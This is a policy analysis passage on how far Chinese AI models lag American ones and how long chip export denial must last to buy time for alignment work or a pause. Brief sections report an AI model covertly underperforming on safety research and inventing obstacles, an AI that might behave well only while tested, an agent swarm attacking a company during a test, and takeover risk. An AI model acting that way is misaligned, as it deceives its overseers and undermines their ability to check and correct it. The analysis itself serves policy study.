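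## How far behind does the hardware gap keep Chinese AI models?

China's best AI models are about seven months behind America's, although its chipmaking is many years behind. The gap shrinks at each step from chipmaking tools to chips to models. If China makes 5-nanometre chips on its own EUV machines in 2038, it will be 18 years behind TSMC, but Huawei's best AI chips are only three to four years behind Nvidia's.

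One reason is that developers can, up to a point, make up for slower chips by buying more of them. A developer whose chips are half as fast can use twice as many, though this takes more electricity and makes the chips harder to connect. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that Chinese developers could match a training cluster built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips by using the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), at about 50% extra cost.

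Chinese developers have also never had to depend on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman note in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, including weaker versions made for export. How far Chinese models lag therefore depends on how much compute their developers can get from any source, and on how soon they learn the best methods for using it.

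### How much compute each country has

The United States has seven to nine times as much AI compute as China, so China has 10 to 12.5% of the two countries' combined total. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine, and *America and China*, Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts it at seven.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected a much smaller gap for the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China. Comparing the number of chips understates the US lead in computing power, because the chips in the United States are faster on average. But the projection also left out chips that Chinese companies had smuggled in or rented abroad, which would narrow the gap.

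National totals exaggerate the gap between competing companies, because several leading developers share the American total. Parrack puts one leading American developer's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. That figure is probably better for judging who can train the better model, while the national ratio matters more for how much work each country can get out of its models.

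Both ratios would be far higher if China had only its own chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP's estimates that 2026 production, measured in Nvidia B300 equivalents, is 6.89 million chips for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The US figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's.

### How testers measure the lag

The US government's AI testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrow a method from school exams. To assess the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) gave each model a capability score θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task is

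1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and looked for the scores that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Then it plotted the scores against release dates and drew a trend line through each country's best models. The lag is the distance in time between the two lines.

DeepSeek's own testing found V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not,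 and a test can't show much of a gap when every leading model scores over 90%. CAISI works for a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek was free to choose afterward.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the index to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This is a fair proxy for comparing countries, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June.

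Other estimates come with less explanation. The Center for a New American Security gives a wide range in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models up to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
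| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, all subjects | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, hacking only | 4 |
| Huxiu, translating CNAS | September 2026 | Chinese and American models | 3 to 12 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Leading developers in each country | 6 to 9 |
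| Ahmed | November 2026 | Where Chinese models may be heading | Up to 9 |

These figures are closer together than they look, because part of the spread comes from how each tester defines a lag. Developers release models every few months, so a country's best score rises in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a tester can count from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, from the one just below it, or between smooth lines fitted to each country's models, and prefers the last method.

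Epoch AI's scores for 2025 illustrate the problem. In July, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3. That put it between two American models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0) from March and OpenAI's o3 (146.8) from April, so the lag was between three and four months. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released new models between September and December that each scored about 145. By December, o3 was more than seven months old. The lag had doubled in under half a year, even though Chinese scores had not fallen. Each score is also uncertain by about three points either way, which is equal to two and a half months of progress at the trend rate.

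Edwards and Emberson's result has a similar discrepancy. They found an average gap of four months, or eight points. At 14 points a year, however, eight points should take about seven months, and eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year. Either the frontier moved unusually fast in early 2026, or the gap in points and the gap in months measure somewhat different things.

Reports that the gap has almost closed usually give it as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) says Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) says Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Converting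 a gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising, and on an easy test the gap shrinks towards zero even if the lag stays the same. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of V4 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with near parity.

### What shortens the lag

When a developer describes a better training method, or releases a model that uses it, rivals can adopt the method without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Even if the developer announces only that something works, rivals have a better idea of where to look.

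A second shortcut is distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by September 2026 American federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts also credit the companies with more efficient engineering. Distillation can't close the gap completely, because outsiders can't question a model until its developer gives them access, and training on the answers then takes time.

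Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. The American and British testing institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was better than GLM-5.2 at breaking into software but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason. This would make sense if American companies block most requests for working attacks, leaving few answers to copy. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier in hacking than it was overall, so the pattern isn't consistent.

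Theft would shorten the lag most abruptly. Parrack considers the American lead an illusion as long as China could steal model weights or training secrets and close much of the gap overnight. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the best open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would catch up only with the stolen model, though, and would have to do its own research or steal again to match the next one.

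Finally, China can pool its scarce chips for one large training run. CSIS argues that the important question is whether a single Chinese developer can gather enough chips to match the best American one, not how many chips China has in total. At the time, the largest American runs used about 100,000 chips, or 2% of the 4.6 million CSIS projected China would have in 2025. It thought China could probably keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, and possibly to a million. But it expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. A run on 2 million would take more than 40% of China's projected 2025 stock.

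### What lengthens the lag

Denying China compute affects a single training run less than any other part of AI development. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses this to explain how China could produce competitive models despite the controls, which affect the whole ecosystem of developers and users more.

DeepSeek's V3 model shows how little outsiders can learn from a final training run. The company reported 2,788,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. About 2,000 chips could do that in 58 days. But Allen told Congress in 2025 that this covered only the final, successful run and left out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek had used to learn how to do it. A developer short of chips can run fewer experiments, so it takes longer to find good ideas.

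Serving customers also takes chips, so a Chinese company must choose between giving them to its users and to its researchers sooner than an American one. Suppose China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount. With a nine-to-one advantage in total compute, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running models, 17 times as much as China's 0.5. Parrack uses this calculation to argue that the United States has room to slow its research. It also supports Patel's point that the gains from AI come from running models at scale, which a lag in months doesn't measure.

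As AI takes over more of the research, compute increasingly determines how fast research goes. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because extra researchers and experiments partly duplicate one another. The relationship is close to a square root, so a nine-fold advantage would make research about three times faster. A Chinese developer that discovered everything for itself would fall nearly six months further behind every year if its rivals' research went 1.9 times faster. But the lag in 2026 was about the same as the average since 2023, so either Chinese developers have made up most of the difference by borrowing, or compute mattered less to research in those years than it does now.

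The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If every frontier American lab doubled its pace of progress, as METR thinks Anthropic roughly has, a seven-month lag would equal 16 points on Epoch AI's index instead of eight.

It is hard to say how much of the lag is due to export controls, because Chinese developers are also short of money, and lifting every control would not close the gap in spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

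### How rising efficiency wears denial down

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraining AI development, cites studies that estimate the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. Egan's figure of a halving every eight months equals 2.8-fold a year, slightly below that range.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give a rough check on the lower end. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10^24, a sixth as many, or a 2.5-fold reduction a year. The true rate must have been higher, because V3 also scored 11 points more than GPT-4.

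Suppose that a capability needs Q units of compute when the leader first reaches it, and that the amount needed falls g-fold each year. After t years it needs Q/g^t. A rival with k times less compute than the leader has Q/k, and that becomes enough when g^t = k. The delay is therefore

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the delay in years.

| Rival has this many times less compute | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
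|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (one leading developer against another) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 (roughly the two countries' totals) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 (roughly China with only its own new chips) | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Each tenfold increase in the compute gap adds 2.1 years to the delay at the slow end of Barnett's range and about seven months at the fast end. Stricter controls therefore have diminishing returns. To delay a capability by ten years at g = 3, the coalition would have to leave China with 59,000 times less compute than the United States.

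Efficiency gains also weaken any control that depends on a fixed number of chips. The November rule on renting applies above roughly 760 H100-equivalents. A training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would fit under that threshold in about four and a half years at g = 3, and in 14 months at g = 60.

The formula's most important assumption is that the rival gets the same algorithms at the same time. If American developers kept their methods secret for a year, that year would be added to the delay. If China had to make all the improvements itself and its research were 1.9 times slower, a ten-fold shortage would set it back about four years instead of two. Keeping algorithms secret and denying chips therefore reinforce each other, and weak security at American companies undermines both.

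The formula also treats the rival's compute as fixed. If it grows c-fold a year, the delay falls to ln(k) / ln(g × c), so if China doubled its compute every year, the delay would fall from 2.1 years to 1.3. But some improvements may work only in very large training runs, so they would help China less than the formula implies. k should be the ratio of compute between the two training runs, and pooling compute can make that much smaller than the ratio between the two countries' totals.

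The observed seven-month lag fits the formula for a wide range of g. It implies g = 9 if the right ratio is 3.5, and g = 43 if the ratio is 9. The lag also reflects borrowed methods and distilled models, so it can't be used to determine how fast efficiency is rising.

### Staying ahead, or keeping a capability out of reach

If algorithms become ten times better, a country with nine times its rival's compute can still do nine times as much, and it will use the improvement to build more capable AI. Sceptics of export controls who point to DeepSeek's efficiency often leave this out. Allen sees some merit in the claim that such gains show the controls have failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejects the further claim that nobody needs huge numbers of advanced chips.

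But as with CoCom's rolling ban on computers, a steady lead only delays the rival in reaching any given capability. If denying China hardware keeps it one year behind and American developers reach some dangerous capability in 2028, China reaches it in 2029, even if the coalition holds together for another two decades.

This adds a second condition to the test. If a strategy needs a capability to stay out of China's reach for N years after the United States first reaches it, N can't exceed the delay in the table, no matter how long the coalition lasts or how slowly substitution comes. At today's ratios, N is at most about two years and possibly only a few months. Slowing research would lengthen the delay more than tightening controls would. If China has a tenth of the compute, cutting g from 3 to 1.5 raises the delay from 2.1 years to 5.7, while widening the compute gap to a hundredfold raises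 it to 4.2. Barnett likewise thinks that governments would probably have to restrict AI research itself to restrain progress for more than a few months.

Buying time for alignment research requires only a relative lead, because the aim is to slow down without being overtaken. Deterrence by sabotage also mostly requires a relative lead, as long as a bid for dominance has to surpass the world's best AI and therefore takes a great many chips. A pause requires a fixed ceiling that nobody crosses, including states and hidden projects with far fewer chips than the leaders. Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading is the hardest of the four strategies to support by denying chips, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains just as useful for that when better models exist elsewhere.

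## How long must denial last to buy time for alignment research?

Buying time for alignment research takes at most about three years of denial if dangerous AI arrives in 2027, and three to six years if it arrives in 2030. The coalition might well hold for that long. The short lead is a bigger problem, because a developer can slow down only for about as long as its nearest rival needs to catch up, and China is about seven months behind.

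Under this strategy, denial keeps Chinese developers short of compute so that an American developer reaches the dangerous stage first. That developer then stops making its AI more capable and works on making it safe. It resumes before a rival reaches the same stage, since a rival with equally capable but less safe AI could cause the disaster the pause was meant to prevent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He warned that in a tight race each side would abandon caution for fear of the other, so "every month of lead will matter for safety".

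How much time a lead buys depends on the rival's speed. If the rival is L months behind and moves at r times the leader's usual pace, it reaches the point where the leader stopped after

L / r

months. With a lag of seven months and r = 1, the leader can stop for seven months. But Chinese developers have kept pace partly by borrowing from American ones. If they had to discover everything themselves, and American research went 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates, r would be about 0.53 and the same lag would buy 13 months. If they stole the leader's model, L would fall to almost zero.

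### Plans A to D

Nobody knows how long it would take to make a dangerous AI safe. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) starts instead from how much time each level of political will could provide.

| Plan | Who backs it | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
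| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none |

Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, puts the chance that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under a fifth plan, E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. These are one person's guesses, and the plans differ in more than time, since a government that cares enough to provide ten years would also spend more on safety. After weighing how likely each plan is, Greenblatt still concludes that safety advocates should mostly work on Plans C and D.

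Denying China chips matters most to Plan B, where the US government protects a national lead. Plan A relies on a form of pause, an agreement to hold AI back for about a decade. Plan C relies on one company's lead over every rival, including American ones, and Plan D has almost no lead to protect.

### Why wait until AI can do the research?

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out Plan C in a 2026 roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They call the roadmap a very rough draft. It assumes that a responsible company leads and that a rival, American or foreign, will overtake it within 1 to 12 months.

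They advise the company to keep advancing its AI until it could do virtually all AI development and technical safety research, then stop and spend most of its lead on safety. After that, the company would hand the management of further AI development to the AIs. It must keep some of its lead, because those AIs will need time to build safe successors before a rival catches up.

A month of slowdown achieves more when AI can do the work of many researchers, which is a reason to stop so late even though it looks reckless. The company also learns more by studying systems close to the ones it fears. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar point about the calls for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time, and he compares studying those models to doing human psychology on bacteria.

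The plan also assumes that the company can keep its AI under control until that stage, through monitoring and restrictions that would work even if the AI were trying to cause harm. Making the AI more capable than that would add danger without much benefit, because people have to understand the AI's research before they can rely on it, and a smarter AI doesn't make them understand any faster.

The roadmap favors slowing down earlier in some circumstances. A company with a large lead has time to do so, and one that is losing control of its AI might need to. The roadmap also considers a case in which American companies coordinate and China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. In that case, American companies would lose almost none of their lead by slowing down early, because China would slow down as well.

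According to the roadmap, the most likely outcome is arguably that misaligned AI takes over, even if a company follows the roadmap. With only months to spend, the company would have to go ahead while the risk was still substantial, and it might never find out how large the risk was. Its methods could also be too slow, or appear to work when they don't, for example if the AI recognises a safety test and behaves well until it is over.

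Some safer options need more time than Plan C provides. One is to emulate human brains in software, so that minds derived from people could supervise AI at its own speed. The roadmap gives a very low-confidence guess that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AI and an enormous budget. Finishing in time is almost hopeless under Plan C and very hard under Plan B.

### How much can AI speed up safety research?

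A slowdown of a few months can be enough only if AI makes safety research much faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers all kinds of AI research, so it is weak evidence about safety work.

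The roadmap predicts that safety research will speed up less than other AI research, because it is harder to check. Researchers can test a new training method by seeing whether scores improve, but they can't cause a catastrophe to test an argument about preventing it. In one estimate, the speed-up of safety research equals the speed-up of AI research raised to the power of 0.6. The table applies that rule to a six-month slowdown.

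| Speed-up of AI research | Speed-up of safety research | Safety work done in six months, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 times | 1 year |
| 5 times | 2.6 times | 1.3 years |
| 15 times | 5.1 times | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 15.8 times | 7.9 years |

Larsen's 80% range for the speed-up when the company should stop is 5 to 100 times, so a six-month slowdown might provide the equivalent of about one to eight years of safety research at today's pace. The upper end is too high, since the authors expect safety research to fall further behind as AI improves. No one knows whether even eight years would be enough.

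All of this assumes that the AI does its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

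The gap correlated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some tasks sound dubious, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases.

If a company lost the same share of its safety output during a six-month slowdown, it would complete less than four months' worth of safety work. Planners who count months should worry if that loss is hidden, because a company that doesn't notice it will end its slowdown too early.

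OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the gap grew during the trial-and-error stage of training. People would therefore have to check much of the AI's safety research, and that part of the slowdown can't be shortened.

### Years of denial for each plan

AI should become able to do nearly all safety research at about the same time as a superhuman AI researcher arrives, or somewhat later. Forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive therefore give a rough value for A. The table uses the formula A + N − R, with R set to one year, the minimum if chip sales resume.

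| Plan | Dangerous stage in 2027 | In 2030 | In 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (1 to 3 years of slowdown) | 1 to 3 years of denial | 4 to 6 years | 13 to 15 years |
| C (2 to 9 months of slowdown) | 2 to 9 months | 3 to 4 years | 12 to 13 years |

If China regained access to rented computing first, R would be about six months shorter and every figure six months longer.

The denial periods in the first two columns look achievable. If coalitions last 10.7 years on average, as global cartels do, this one has a 76% chance of holding for three more years and a 57% chance of holding for six. China is also unlikely to be making advanced chips in volume on its own machines by 2032. The period in the last column is much less promising, because denial would have to continue past the date when most forecasts expect China to have its own immersion DUV machines.

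But the lead must also be as long as the slowdown, and the Dutch government cannot turn a seven-month lead into a three-year one just by maintaining denial for longer. If Chinese developers could borrow nothing from now on, the lag might grow to about 13 months by the end of 2027 and two years by the end of 2029. Each month of lag would then allow almost two months of slowdown, so Plan B would be feasible by the end of 2027. It would help in this one respect if dangerous AI arrived later, because the lead would have longer to grow.

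That calculation is optimistic, because stopping Chinese developers from borrowing depends more on security at American companies than on chips.

### A lead for safety and a lead for power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei proposes to slow autocracies "for a few years" by denying them chips and chipmaking tools. Democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. He doubts that denial can slow autocracies for longer, because they will eventually make their own chips.

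Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if it tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. China would then match the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects such a lead to help safety because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. It also expects the lead to reinforce itself by attracting allies and talent and giving the United States leverage over China.

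The second purpose is more prominent in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, where he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

By September Amodei had become more worried about safety. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He now thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking tools from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

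In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for AI legislation. Amodei's latest position is that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, as *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December.

Each month of lead used to slow down for alignment research reduces the advantage that remains. With an 18-month lead, a year of slowdown leaves six months. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, and the three-year gap in his military comparison is longer than that lead even before any slowdown. Amodei acknowledges a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of autocracies.

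Chip controls alone would probably not produce the lead Anthropic describes. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. By the formula for algorithmic efficiency, that advantage would delay China by 12 months if the compute needed for a given capability falls 11-fold a year, and by 24 months if it falls 3.3-fold, which is a plausible range. But the United States already has seven to nine times China's compute, and at those rates going from nine to eleven adds only a month or two. Most of the improvement on today's seven-month lead would have to come from preventing distillation and theft.

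In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. For alignment, it is fairly clear that the lead has to cover AI that can do AI research and last as long as the slowdown. The question about China's reaction is harder. A government that expects its rival to use a lead for lasting dominance has more reason to steal models and hurry, and both would shorten the lead available for safety.

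### What if American companies race each other?

Denial lengthens only the lead over China. American rivals can buy all the chips they can afford, so a company that stops has only as much time as its lead over the closest rival that keeps going. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies near the frontier and one in China. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On that evidence, neither company could stop for even a month without falling behind the other, however long the coalition lasts.

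A lead doesn't make anyone slow down either. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after working there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

Supporters of denial reply that American law binds American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei would handle the race among companies in democracies through common standards and regulation. If one rule bound all of them, they could slow down together for as long as their lead over China allowed. Denial would help such a rule pass, since fear of losing to China is one of the main arguments against it.

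The events of 2026 show that companies and governments will hold back a model for a while:

| Model | Who held it back | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, because of its hacking ability | Only selected partners got it in April; a model of the same class went on general release in June |
| Anthropic's best models | The US government | Off the market for 20 days in June |
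| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, because of poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI shelved its October release and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports the 20-day hold, and a September Reuters report covers the shelving of GPT-6.1. OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The delay didn't hurt the company much, since its next model tied with Anthropic's best.

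These cases are encouraging but fall short of what Plan C needs. The delays lasted from a few weeks to about two months, at the bottom of Greenblatt's range. More importantly, these were delays to releases, not necessarily to internal work. A company can keep a model from its customers while using it to build the next one, and AI that speeds up its own development is dangerous inside the company before it is released. Plan C would require a company to stop that internal work as well, and no company is known to have done so during these three delays.

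The people who would carry out a joint slowdown have at least supported it publicly. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed to pace their development, Parekh reports, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether it keeps its promises, and he wants governments to require the same of its competitors. But he warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

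*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, speculates that a slowdown by American companies alone might preserve their lead. If Chinese models improve mainly by copying American ones, slower American releases would slow Chinese progress without a treaty. This is the case of low r, and also the roadmap's case of an early slowdown that gives up almost nothing. The essay admits that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and that Chinese developers have invented several techniques that American companies now use. China's lag has stayed near seven months for three years, which fits the theory but would also fit two countries progressing independently at the same speed. The way to find out is to slow down and see whether China does too, but if it doesn't, the American lead will shrink.

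The legal route may also be too slow. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, which is too long if the dangerous stage arrives in 2027. Until a law passes, a slowdown depends on the president's willingness to order one, as in June, or on companies keeping the promises their leaders made in September.

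## How long must denial last to support a pause?

Denial must last about three or four years if China agrees to a pause in 2029, and about thirteen if China refuses and the pause lasts ten years. Without an agreement, only a shortage of chips keeps Chinese developers below the ceiling, so the coalition has to maintain the shortage until the pause ends. With an agreement, inspections replace export controls. Each side counts the other's chips and checks how they are used, and China can make its own chips as long as inspectors can track them after they leave the factory.

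For an imposed pause, the required duration is still A + N − R, where N is the length of the pause. For an agreed pause it is

T + V − R

where T is the number of years until the two governments sign and V is the number of years inspection then takes to work. The length of the pause drops out. The table assumes that they sign a year before AI reaches the dangerous stage, that V is one to two years and that R is again one year.

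| Pause | Dangerous stage in 2027 | In 2030 | In 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, 10 years long | 10 years of denial | 13 years | 22 years |
| Imposed, 25 years long | 25 years | 28 years | 37 years |
| Agreed, any length | 1 year at most | 3 to 4 years | 12 to 13 years |

If coalitions last 10.7 years on average, as global cartels do, this one has a 69% chance of holding for four more years, a 30% chance of holding for thirteen and a 7% chance of holding for 28. The first column requires only one year because it assumes that Washington and Beijing sign an agreement now.

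### Can denial alone impose a pause?

American and allied governments could pause their own developers by law and rely on the chip shortage to hold China to the same limit. A ten-year pause of this kind would have to last beyond the mid-2030s, when China will probably be making 7-nanometre chips on its own machines.

It would fail long before then, because today's compute gap keeps China at most about two years behind on any given capability. Chinese developers would slow down once they had no newer American models to copy, but a shortage of chips wouldn't make them stop at the ceiling. Denial by itself could therefore support a pause of several months to perhaps two years.

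Holding China back for longer would mean attacking its data centres. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a plan of this sort forces the American president to choose by 2031 between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.

### What Plan A asks of the two governments

The AI Futures Project instead recommends an agreed pause, which it calls Plan A. Its plan letters roughly match those used by Greenblatt, whose Plan A also relies on strong international cooperation. Hamamoto reports that five authors of the AI Futures Project's plan put the chance that governments carry it out at between 3% and 15%.

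In the scenario, AI would take over AI research in 2030 and superintelligence would soon follow. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. The first year's measures are crude but easy to check:

- Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales, beginning with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.
- Within a year, the declarations cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
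- Each government sends inspectors to the other's data centres and chip factories.
- Companies stop all new training but can keep running the models they have.

By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Research restarts in 2030 under joint rules. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the two governments keep it at that level while researchers work on alignment. They resume development towards superintelligence in 2040. Most of the decade is therefore a slowdown, with a full halt of about a year at the start and a cap on capabilities for the last five years.

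Plan A co-author Eli Lifland estimates that it would take about six years to get from AI that automates coding to AI that could seize control under the plan, compared with one year in an all-out race. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% in the race. Hamamoto takes these percentages from one of the plan's supplements. All of these estimates are guesses by one co-author in support of the plan.

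The chokepoint survives under Plan A, but China joins the states that control it. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains on Astral Codex Ten that both governments would order chipmakers to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check compliance. These rules would apply to both SMIC and TSMC. Once auditors are counting SMIC's output, the pause depends much less on the Dutch refusal to sell it scanners.

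### Getting inspection ready

Inspectors must check that known data centres are being used as declared, and that no other large data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist without their knowledge.

For known data centres, inspectors can begin with simple methods, such as reading purchase records and visiting the sites. Permanent monitoring is harder because it has to show that a company isn't training a forbidden model, while protecting the company's secrets and its customers' data. Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that the necessary technology is one to two years away. He has recommended grants to groups that are building it, so he knows the field but also has reason to be hopeful.

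Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more cautious about AI on mobile devices in sensitive areas, especially weapons, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles. A pause on training in large data centres avoids those obstacles. Harack also thinks research now could make later agreements easier to reach by lowering the cost of verification and reducing security concerns.

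Engineers can start work before a treaty is signed. If they begin now and need two years, the devices will be ready before a signing in 2029, and V shrinks to the time needed to install them. If they start only after the signing and the work takes four years, the required duration of denial rises from three or four years to six. Each year of early work therefore shortens the required denial by up to a year, and starting early should be much easier than persuading the Netherlands and Japan to continue denial for another year.

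### How far could a covert project get?

A government that signs a pause agreement could still hide some chips and use them to develop AI in secret. Most chips are hard to hide because they sit in data centres the size of small towns with their own power plants, and investigators could trace many of the rest through sales records from Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

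In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world total is about 200 million at the start of 2029. Companies use around half of that total for AI research and development. The covert project can use new algorithms that leak to it, but it can't obtain much more compute. To keep those leaks small, the two governments in Plan A get most of their progress from bigger data centres and hold back research on algorithms.

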